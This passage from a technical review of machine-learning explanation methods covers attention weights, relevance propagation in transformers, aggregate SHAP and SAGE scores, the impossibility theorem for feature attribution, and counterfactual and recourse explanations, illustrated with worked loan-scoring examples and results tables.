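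This reply weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but heatmaps still can't be judged by their appearance alone. Researchers continue to use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heatmaps changed greatly when the weights were randomized, and concludes that they show what the model sees. The result isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

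### Attention weights

Modern language models are *transformers*, networks that process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* updates a token by mixing in information from other tokens, using a computed weight for each one. These weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like ready-made importance scores.

Jain and Wallace disputed this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the rest of the model.

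The main difficulty is that an attention weight measures how much of a token's information the network mixes in, but not how that information affects the output. A token with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its information has no effect on the output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 contributes 5 if its information would add 50 at full weight. The weights are also the same whichever possible answer is being explained.

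*Attention rollout* multiplies attention weights across layers to trace them back to the input, but it still leaves out the information the weights are applied to. You et al. compared its scores with those from leave-out attribution. For BERT, a language model from 2018, the average correlation was 0.08 on short film reviews and 0.04 on long ones. Attention weights can help a researcher see where information might flow, but given these low correlations, they are a poor substitute for an importance score.

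### Relevance scores for language models

To use LRP on a transformer, an analyst needs a rule for dividing relevance between the attention weights and the token information they multiply. CP-LRP (2022) treats the weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the information. AttnLRP (2024) gives half to each and passes the weights' half back to the parts of the network that computed the weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that both methods are equivalent to gradient × input with a few operations changed. Both can score every token with one forward and one backward pass.

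They tested the methods on grammar, where the right explanation is fairly clear. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys". They started with about 29,000 natural sentences, kept those where the model preferred the correct verb form, and explained the difference between its scores for the singular and plural forms. The table shows how often at least one of the two top-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. ALTI-Logit is another method that works layer by layer to divide up the output.

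| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

The plain gradient was as good as AttnLRP on BERT but little better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed so much between model families. An analyst therefore can't assume the best method for one language model will be best for another.

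### Comparison with a method that needs no access

You and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify the tokens that affect BERT's output. They removed tokens from film reviews in order of importance, once with the most important first and once with the least important first. Good scores make the output fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so a larger gap between the two is better. Leave-out attribution, which needs only the model's outputs, served as a comparison:

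| Method | Gap, short reviews | Gap, long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-out attribution | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On short reviews, access to the model's internals hardly improved the result. On long ones, the two relevance methods had about twice the gap of leave-out attribution, probably because a long review repeats its verdict, which makes leave-out attribution fail as it did with the treaty documents. The relevance methods also needed much less computation.

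Looking inside the model does not guarantee a good explanation. Integrated Gradients did worse than leave-out attribution on both sets of reviews. A different reference input might have helped, but Arras and colleagues point out that analysts usually have no known right answer to guide that choice.

Relevance propagation also did well in biology. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested explanations of large models of gene activity by masking the genes with the highest scores. Relevance propagation came first on every architecture, ahead of Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and attention rollout. In one comparison, AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, scored 1.283, while attention rollout scored 0.017.

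### Explaining a language model's mistakes

Relevance scores can also explain why a model chose a wrong token over a right one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference between the two tokens' scores among the tokens of the prompt. In one example, a user asks for a Japanese travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas. The small model Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. AttnLRP shows that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, but clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

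On 60 such failures, they masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. They had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. The comparison did not include leave-out attribution or SHAP, so it doesn't show whether an analyst needed access to the model's internals to find these tokens.

The method also requires a clear first mistake and an alternative token that would have led to a correct answer. Tan and colleagues found such a pair in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Even when they found one, many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote 0 instead of 1 after "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4". Scores for the prompt's tokens don't show how the model calculated the power.

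### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows how relevance passes through the layers between the prompt and the output. In Tan and colleagues' version, each node is the network's internal state for one token at one layer, and each link shows how much relevance one state passes to another. They compute a score for every state, then trace each important state back to earlier layers as if it were an output. Finally, they remove weak links and everything that doesn't lead to the answer.

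In one example, a prompt asks Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request and then suggest two names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First", the word that followed the request in the prompt, instead of opening the brackets. Scores for the prompt's tokens did little to explain the error. In the graph, support for the brackets overtook support for "First" at layer 16, but "First" gained more in the later layers. It finished 5.25 points ahead, making it about 190 times as likely as the brackets.

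Such readings require a good deal of judgment. When two of the researchers first sorted failures by whether the token scores or the graph explained them, they agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the categories, their agreement on the coding failures rose from 47% to 88%.

Ameisen and colleagues described a finer kind of attribution graph in 2025. They train a *transcoder*, a substitute for part of the network in which only a few units are active at a time, so a person can often tell what each one represents. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph might lead from "Dallas" through a unit for Texas to "Austin". No method that only compares inputs with outputs could show this middle step directly. But Tan and colleagues note that such graphs take a lot of computing and expert work, usually cover only short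 prompts, and require new transcoders for every model. The graph is also built from the substitute, so it can be wrong about the original network wherever the two differ.

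## Can explanations of single predictions be added up into an account of the whole model?

Analysts often explain every prediction in a dataset and then combine the results into one score per feature. The usual choice is the *mean absolute SHAP value*: take the feature's Shapley value in every case, drop the sign, and average. In the loan model, income moves every applicant's score by 40 points in one direction or the other, so its mean absolute value is 40. Bankruptcy has a Shapley value of −196 for the 2% of applicants who have one and +4 for everybody else, so its average is

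0.02 × 196 + 0.98 × 4 = 7.84

Without dropping the signs, both averages would be exactly 0.

Many scientists use these averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent examples. One team used them to pick the top 20 of 48 medical variables in a model of physiological age, and another used them to pick 4 of 32 features in a study of wastewater treatment.

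### Ways of combining local scores

Lundberg and colleagues recommend mean absolute SHAP values over total gain. In the earlier example, a lender adds 80 points only for applicants with both a high income and a long-held job. Total gain was 400 for one feature and 800 for the other, but the mean absolute SHAP value is 20 for both. If the lender adds another 10 points for a long-held job, the mean absolute SHAP value correctly rises to 25 for the job and stays at 20 for income.

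The mean absolute value is only one way to combine local scores, and others give different results for the loan model:

| Combined score | Income | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 40 | 7.84 |
| Mean squared SHAP value | 1,600 | 784 |
| Largest absolute SHAP value | 40 | 196 |
| Mean absolute LIME weight | 80 | 200 |

The first two are the most common, according to Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. Squaring gives more weight to rare large values, so income leads by a factor of two instead of five. LIME's weights rank bankruptcy first because they don't depend on how rare it is. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) cites earlier evidence that the choice of aggregation also affects how well combined LIME explanations describe a model.

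These averages also vary from sample to sample. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, the mean absolute SHAP value of bankruptcy would be 5.91 with 15 bankruptcies and 9.75 with 25. *φ-Table* (2025) observes that global SHAP results usually appear as a ranking, without direction or any measure of uncertainty or stability. Whitehouse and colleagues developed what they describe as the first method to calculate confidence intervals for such averages. The method is simpler for squares than for absolute values, which have a kink at zero that must be smoothed out.

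### Plotting every local value

Lundberg and colleagues object that a single number mixes up how large an effect is and how many cases it concerns. A feature that moved every applicant's score by 7.84 points would get the same average as bankruptcy. They propose the *SHAP summary plot*, or beeswarm plot, which has a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each case. A dot's horizontal position is the Shapley value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. Dots that would overlap are stacked.

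For the loan model, the income row would have two equal piles of dots at −40 and +40. The bankruptcy row would have one tall pile at +4 and a few dots far to the left at −196. A reader could see that bankruptcies are rare but lower the score a lot.

Lundberg and colleagues used such a plot for a model of mortality in the United States. The data came from a health survey of the early 1970s, with 79 features for 14,407 people, of whom 4,785 had a recorded death before 1992. They trained boosted trees to predict the logarithm of the death rate. Age had the highest average, followed by sex. Being a man added about 0.6 to the predicted logarithm, as much as being seven years older, which multiplies the predicted death rate by about 1.8.

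Blood protein had low average importance, but its row in the plot had a long tail of dots to the right because high blood protein greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Many other medical measurements had similar tails, always toward higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues explain that an abnormal measurement can signal an early death in many ways, but few measurements signal an unusually long life.

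A related plot shows one feature's Shapley values against the feature's own values. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the contribution of blood pressure ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, a spread that an average over the dataset would hide. Most of the spread came from age, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

Summary plots still rely on an average to order features. According to its documentation, SHAP's *beeswarm plot* shows ten features by default, ordered by mean absolute SHAP value. With 79 features, the plot can therefore omit a feature that has a large effect on only a few predictions. The documentation suggests sorting by maximum absolute value to find such features, but then one faulty record can put a feature at the top.

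### A SHAP value of zero on all real data

Analysts are tempted to drop a feature when its average importance is low, but a Shapley value of 0 for a single prediction is not enough reason to drop it. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) give the example of cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), where x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 at x₁ = ¼ but not at most other points. They recommend checking whether the value varies across all inputs.

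That check works in their example because the two features are independent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that when features are dependent, a feature's Shapley value can be 0 in every real case even though the output depends on that feature. They used an optimisation program to construct such functions, including one whose real inputs all lie on a ring.

A lender with two features is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that retired applicants always draw a pension and other applicants never do. The model gives these scores:

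| Job status | Pension | Share of applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | No | 25% | 620 |
| Self-employed | No | 25% | 580 |
| Retired | Yes | 50% | 600 |
| Employed | Yes | None | 540 |
| Self-employed | Yes | None | 660 |
| Retired | No | None | 600 |

The mean score is 600. For an employed applicant, the Shapley value of job status with marginal filling-in averages two steps:

1. If job status comes first, the analyst fills in the pension from all applicants, half of whom have one. The average of 620 and 540 is 580, so job status contributes −20.
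2. If the pension comes first, the average over all job statuses without a pension is 600. Adding the job status raises it to 620, a contribution of +20.

The two contributions cancel, so job status gets 0 and the pension gets the whole +20. For self-employed applicants the signs reverse, and job status again gets 0. For retired applicants both steps are 0. The mean absolute SHAP value of job status is therefore 0. But employed and self-employed applicants both lack a pension, so without job status the lender couldn't tell them apart, even though their scores differ by 40 points.

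The cancellation depends on the scores of 540 and 660, which no real applicant receives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose including off-data inputs in the average. An analyst shuffles each column separately, computes SHAP values for the shuffled rows and averages their absolute values. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled rows combine a pension with employment or self-employment. Job status has a SHAP value of −40 or +40 in these rows, so its average absolute value rises from 0 to 10.

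They prove that if a feature's Shapley value is 0 for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations, including the real ones. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if the mean absolute Shapley value on the shuffled data is at most ε, some function without the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar guarantee, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP's estimates, even if those estimates are poor approximations of the true Shapley values.

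The guarantee for small values is weak in practice. A constant can approximate any outputs between 0 and 1 with a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(4d²). This threshold is 0.0025 for 10 features and 0.00004 for the 79 features of the mortality data. The error is also averaged over shuffled rows, and real combinations of feature values may make up only a small part of them.

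It isn't clear how often trained models behave like the constructed examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that scientists mostly use the averages to study the top features and are careful about removing the others. They also say that better methods exist for eliminating features. Their shuffling step is still worthwhile for anyone who uses SHAP to eliminate features, because it takes a few lines of code and doesn't change the SHAP software.

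### Dividing the loss instead of the prediction

Mean absolute SHAP values measure how much a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. SAGE measures predictiveness instead. Covert and colleagues define v(S) as the fall in average loss when the model is given the features in S, compared with predicting the mean for everyone. They then use the Shapley formula to divide the total fall among the features.

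In the loan model, predicting without any features gives an average squared error of 2,384 plus the noise. Adding income lowers the error by 1,600 and adding the bankruptcy record lowers it by 784, regardless of which is added first. These reductions are the SAGE values, and they add up to the model's total predictive power.

SAGE values are also averages of local scores, but the local scores divide the loss for one case. Suppose the outcome for the applicant with a high income and a bankruptcy is exactly the predicted 440. Predicting 596 would give a squared error of 156² = 24,336. Knowing only the high income raises the prediction to 636 and makes the error worse, so income gets a negative share:

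| Applicant | Share of applicants | Fall in loss due to income | Fall in loss due to bankruptcy record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no bankruptcy | 49% | 1,760 | 176 |
| Low income, no bankruptcy | 49% | 1,440 | −144 |
| High income, bankruptcy | 1% | −6,240 | 30,576 |
| Low income, bankruptcy | 1% | 9,440 | 46,256 |
| Average (SAGE) | | 1,600 | 784 |

Computing SAGE from local explanations is slow. Covert and colleagues instead pick a case and an order of the features at random, reveal the features one by one, and record how the loss changes each time. Averaging over many draws gives the global values without a precise explanation of any single case. In their experiments, using local explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as this sampling method.

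A feature can move a model's predictions without making them more accurate, as in the earlier tree that memorised serial numbers. The serial number adds noise to the tree's predictions for new applicants. If this noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, the serial number's mean absolute SHAP value is about 40, the same as for income. Its SAGE value is −2,500, because the predictions would be better without it, whereas its permutation importance was 0.

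Covert and colleagues tested whether the summed scores of a group of features predict how well a model performs when retrained on that group. They retrained models on several thousand groups from each of five datasets. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and was close to the best on the other two. Its advantage was often small. On bank marketing data, for example, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. Scores from leaving out one feature at a time did much worse on some datasets, with a correlation of 0.26 on credit records, compared with 0.96 for SAGE.

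A high SAGE value isn't always a reason to keep a feature. Suppose the lender again has two income columns that always agree. With conditional filling-in, SAGE gives each column 800 and bankruptcy 784. Keeping only the top two features would therefore drop the bankruptcy record and raise the loss by 784, whereas dropping one income column would not raise it at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen that show the same problem for Shapley values in general.

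### Finding faults in a deployed model

Dividing the loss by feature can also reveal a fault that the total loss doesn't show. Lundberg and colleagues tested this with 147,000 procedures from two hospitals. Their model used 2,185 features to predict how long a procedure would take. They trained it on the first year of records, then simulated deployment by running it on the next three years.

The labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 were deliberately swapped two-thirds of the way through the data. The overall loss showed no sign of the error because few procedures took place in those rooms. But a plot of the loss due to the room 6 feature changed abruptly, because the feature lowered the loss before the swap and raised it afterwards.

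The same kind of plot revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The general anaesthesia feature had a short spike in its loss, which the team traced to a broken link in one hospital's record system that left a field blank. The feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, became less useful over time and eventually made predictions worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the procedure took.

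These results are more convincing than the room swap, where the researchers knew which feature to look at and when. A hospital that monitored all 2,185 features would see some sudden changes by chance and need a rule for deciding which to investigate. SAGE can serve a similar purpose for whole batches of data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the bank marketing data, or recorded call length in different units, the change showed up in the altered feature's SAGE value.

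### From a global ranking to one case

A global ranking can't be turned back into explanations of single predictions, because an average of 7.84 for bankruptcy doesn't show which applicants lost 196 points. Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford explain in *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance in Nonlinear Regression* (2023) why medicine needs both kinds of score. Researchers want to know which genes are associated with a disease across a population, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether a gene has an unusual effect in a particular patient.

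Local Shapley values can also contain information that seems irrelevant to the case. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a model that returns x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is at most 0 and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. All features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. When x₆ is negative, changing x₃ alone doesn't affect the output. Its Shapley value is still x₃/4, because x₃ is added before x₆ in half of the possible feature orders, and until x₆ is added, the other formula has a 50% chance of applying. The active feature x₁ gets 3x₁/4. With x₁ = 0.1 and x₃ = 0.8, the inactive feature gets 0.2 and the active one gets 0.075.

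Amoukou and Brunel measured what share of the active features each method ranked at the top for this model. The share was 41% for local Shapley values, 53% for LIME, and 50% for a global LOCO ranking. They conclude that the two local methods are unreliable. The Shapley result is partly due to the choice of test, which considers only the formula that applies to each case, while a Shapley value compares the case with the average over both formulas.

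### Importance within a subgroup

Scores for subgroups fall between local and global scores. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) calls them *regional explanations* and describes them as exceptions to the model's global behaviour. They are useful when a feature matters in different ways for different people, but they can mislead.

Suppose the lender wants to know what matters for applicants with a bankruptcy and computes permutation importance on that group alone. All of them have the same bankruptcy entry, so shuffling it changes nothing, and its importance is 0. The feature that costs each of them 200 points appears irrelevant. SHAP values have the same problem if the reference includes only the group. The result changes when the comparison is with all applicants:

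| Measure for applicants with a bankruptcy | Income | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, values from the group | 3,200 | 0 |
| Permutation importance, values from all applicants | 3,200 | 39,200 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, reference is the group | 40 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, reference is all applicants | 40 | 196 |

The zeros are correct if the goal is to find what distinguishes bankrupt applicants from one another, but they don't explain why the group has low scores. A subgroup analysis should therefore state where its replacement values or reference came from.

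*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) restricts the reference to the subgroup and aims to find subgroups in which each feature's effect is simple. In one example, the model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The average effect of x₁ over all cases is zero, but after a split on x₂ it is 3x₁ in one group and −3x₁ in the other. To find such splits, the algorithm compares each feature's effect on its own with its effect when all the others are known. The two differ only if features interact, so the algorithm splits the data where this reduces the difference most.

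For a model of hourly bike rentals, the method split the data by working day and time of day. No feature mattered much in the early morning. Later in the day, temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days and less on working days. A single ranking for all hours would have hidden this reversal. The working-day feature scores 0 within the groups it defines, as bankruptcy does in the loan example. The method works best when effects change abruptly, since gradual changes may require many small groups.

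Amoukou and Brunel avoid the zero by comparing each group with models trained on everyone. Their method, R-LOCO, works as follows:

1. Train one model with all the features and one without each feature, using the whole dataset.
2. For every case, record how much the loss rises when each feature is missing.
3. Group cases with similar patterns of loss.
4. Average the rises within each group.

In the loan model, this splits bankruptcy's global LOCO score of 784 into separate scores of 38,416 for bankrupt applicants and 16 for the others. Income's score is 1,600 in both groups.

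In the model with two formulas, R-LOCO placed 97% of the active features at the top. Step 3 can fail, for example, when the output is x₂ for positive x₁ and −x₂ for negative x₁. Leaving out either feature then raises the squared error by the same amount in both cases, so the method can't separate the two groups. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording whether the prediction rises or falls when a feature is left out.

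## Does a high score mean that changing the feature would change the prediction?

A high score is no guarantee of that, and two models with a single feature are enough to show why. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the mean prediction:

| Outputs at x = 0, 1, 2 | Mean output | Shapley value at x = 1 | Effect of raising x from 1 to 2 |
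|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 8 | 6 | +4 | −2 |
| 0, 6, 12 | 6 | 0 | +6 |

In the first row the score is positive, but raising x lowers the output. In the second row the score is 0, although any change in x moves the output by at least 6 points.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the same problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

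- *Completeness:* the scores add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction over the reference. This is the efficiency axiom of Shapley values.
- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP with marginal filling-in and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Together, these fix the score of any feature that contributes a separate term fⱼ to the model:

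φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − mean of fⱼ over the reference

The mean includes predictions at values far from the input, so the model's behaviour there can change the score even if the model stays the same near the input. Let x be equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and take two models that both predict 5 at x = 1. One model's prediction rises from 0 at x = 0 to 10 at x = 2, and the other's falls from 10 to 0. If both predict −11 at x = 3, both have a mean of 1 and a score of +4 at x = 1. If both predict 21 at x = 3, both scores are −4. The score therefore doesn't show whether the prediction rises or falls as x increases near the input.

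The proof does the same for continuous features. For any behaviour near the input and any score, it constructs a model with both by adding a straight line with the right slope outside the neighbourhood. This assumes that part of the reference lies outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models includes such piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent exactly.

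Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Let p be the user's lowest chance of being right about any rising model, and q the lowest chance for any falling model. The theorem implies that p + q is at most 1. The user can reach 1 without looking at the scores, either by flipping a coin (½ + ½) or by always answering "rising" (1 + 0), so in this sense using the scores is no better than random guessing.

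This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't prove that SHAP misleads users about the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over simple models such as ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. If the reference has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. The slope and the score therefore have opposite signs for about 31% of the models.

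### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained models using five tabular datasets (wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three datasets of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset. On the seven classification datasets, average accuracy on new cases ranged from 80% to 100%.

For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted two things: whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output varied unusually strongly. They tried 40 cut-offs for a "high" score to avoid depending on a single one.

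SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients at slightly altered copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was near chance on images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the reference was each feature's average than when it was each feature's minimum.

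The results for tables are more worrying for a lender. The image test covered slight changes to single pixels, which few people would want to know about. LIME's good results also come from a version that fits slopes to small random changes around the input. The standard software, which sorts values into bins, might not do as well.

### Where a reliable answer is possible

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. Even so, finding the slope requires dividing the Shapley value by the feature's value minus its mean. In the loan model, a clean record has a Shapley value of +4 and is 0.02 below the mean of b, so the slope is 4/(−0.02) = −200. A low income has a Shapley value of −40 and is 1 below the mean, so the slope is +40. In both cases, the slope and the Shapley value have opposite signs.

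Wherever the gradient exists, it correctly describes the effect of a very small change in a feature, but it doesn't show how small the change must be. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line with slope 1, yet its gradient varies between −9 and 11. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses noisy lines like this to show how little a gradient may reveal.

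An explanation can be called *informative* if knowing it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well the set can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the model's steepness and curvature are limited, and SHAP becomes informative when the trees are shallow. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to stay valid in a region around the input.

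Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such assurances, current local explanations of complex models are meaningless. This conclusion goes further than their proofs, which assume that the reader knows only the model's broad class, whereas a developer who has tested a model usually knows more.

The most direct way to learn what a change would do is to make it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries this takes if the output can't change faster than the feature. Suppose a user wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, a random query has a 0.4 chance of revealing the effect, so five queries have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of revealing it. If ten features may have to change together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and it takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect the effect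 more than 90% of the time.

### Methods that drop the axioms

Since the theorem depends on completeness and linearity, a method without them might do better. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the usual axioms are too restrictive. It shows that for smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness and linearity and gives unused features a score of 0 must score each feature by the gradient times the feature's distance from the reference, plus a remainder that is zero for linear models.

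This approach keeps only linearity. It assigns scores to simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then combines those scores to get the scores for other models. One version scores each feature by its partial dependence, which is the model's average output with the feature held at its current value. For the model with outputs 0, 10 and 8, that score would be 10 at x = 1, which still doesn't show the output at x = 2.

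Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rank the internal parts of a language model by training scores to minimise a loss that the analyst chooses for the task. The theorem doesn't apply, because only the order of the scores matters and they don't have to add up to any particular total. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended this approach of defining the task and optimising for it. Such a method may still be unreliable even though the theorem doesn't apply to it, so it has to be tested on each task.

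### Comparison with the reference

Defenders of attribution can reply that it measures a different change. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) describes a marginal Shapley value as the expected change in output when a random individual's feature is set to the value it has for the individual whose prediction is being explained, averaged over all orders of the features. In the model with outputs 0, 10 and 8, moving a random case to x = 1 raises the output by 4 on average. The score is correct, but it doesn't predict what happens when x moves away from 1.

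An analyst can also choose a reference that matches the reader's question. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the model is x₁·x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (1, 0). Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The reference differs from the input only in x₂, so the score of 1 is exactly how much the prediction would fall if x₂ changed to 0. With such a reference, however, the calculation only gives what the analyst could get by running the model directly on the changed input.

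Many readers don't know what a score measures. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. The SHAP value of age is −0.22 for a patient aged 43 and about 0 for patients aged 53, so the doctor may infer that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. But in one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values rise with age in this way even though the patient's predicted risk falls when only age increases.

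Plotting SHAP values at several ages can't rule this out, because the SHAP values of other features may change with age too. Suppose the model is 3x₁ + 4x₁x₂ and each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. If x₂ = −1, raising x₁ from −1 to +1 raises the Shapley value of x₁ from −1 to +1. But the Shapley value of x₂ falls from +2 to −2, so the output falls from +1 to −1. A feature's SHAP values show the effect of changing it only if the model is *additive*, meaning it is a sum of one-feature functions.

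Günther and colleagues propose that developers supply an *explanation card* with each explanation. For the doctor, the card shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and the largest and smallest actual changes in their predictions as age varies. If these limits are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP values to predict the effect of age. The limits come from querying the model directly with altered ages, so they provide a check on SHAP.

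### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change to the input that would reverse a decision. Formally, it is the smallest change v for which

decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

An exact solution also guarantees that no smaller change would work. Most software just searches for some nearby input with a different decision, which doesn't rule out a smaller change.

Attribution can't replace this search, because it explains the score and not the decision. The loan applicant with a low income and a bankruptcy has a score of 360 and Shapley values of −40 and −196. These values don't depend on the score the lender requires, but the way to get approved does:

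| Required score | Changes that lead to approval |
|---|---|
| 400 | Either a high income or no bankruptcy |
| 500 | No bankruptcy |
| 600 | A high income and no bankruptcy together |

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that even the feature with the largest Shapley value may be irrelevant to a decision. In their example, a system says yes if

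A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

is at least 1. When all three features equal 1, the total is 22, and the Shapley values relative to a reference of zeros are 6, 6 and 10. But A₃ only adds to the total if A₁ or A₂ is 1, and then the total is at least 1 anyway. A₃ therefore never affects the decision.

Computing Shapley values for the decision itself gives ½, ½ and 0, which correctly excludes A₃. However, a system that outputs yes only when A₁ and A₂ are both 1 has the same Shapley values. Setting either feature to 0 reverses that system's decision, but the original system's decision changes only if both become 0. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that reverses the decision when changed, where changing only some of them would not. This definition distinguishes the two systems. They concede that importance scores were never designed to explain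 decisions.

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that a single counterfactual shows which features to change but doesn't rank them. A counterfactual may also change features that don't help answer the reader's question, a limitation that *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes in general terms. For example, a counterfactual that changes only the loan amount doesn't show an applicant the effect of a higher income.

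### Advice for refused applicants

Lenders often use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons they give for refusing an applicant. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether such reasons help applicants. On HELOC, a dataset of 5,842 people with home-equity credit, a logistic regression refused 56.1%. Of those refused, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% could not reverse it at all.

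Cheon and colleagues then listed the four highest-scoring features for each refused applicant. In 77.3% of cases with SHAP and 92.7% with LIME, changing just one of the four would not have reversed the decision, whichever one was chosen. Many of these failures were unavoidable, because no single feature could have reversed the decision for 59% of the applicants. Among the 41% who had such a feature, SHAP's four included at least one for slightly more than half, and LIME's for fewer than a fifth. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, improved SHAP's results only a little.

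They propose a *responsiveness score*, the share of a person's possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. Suppose a lender rejects a 24-year-old applicant who has three loans and no guarantor. If having two loans or none would lead to approval, but having one would not, the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. If every feature scores 0, the lender knows that changing one feature alone would not lead to approval.

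Applicants also need to know the direction and size of the change. In another of the team's tests, a boosted-tree model would have approved an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income fell by at least 581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of the available credit, would have been approved after cutting this to 66%, but not to 55%.

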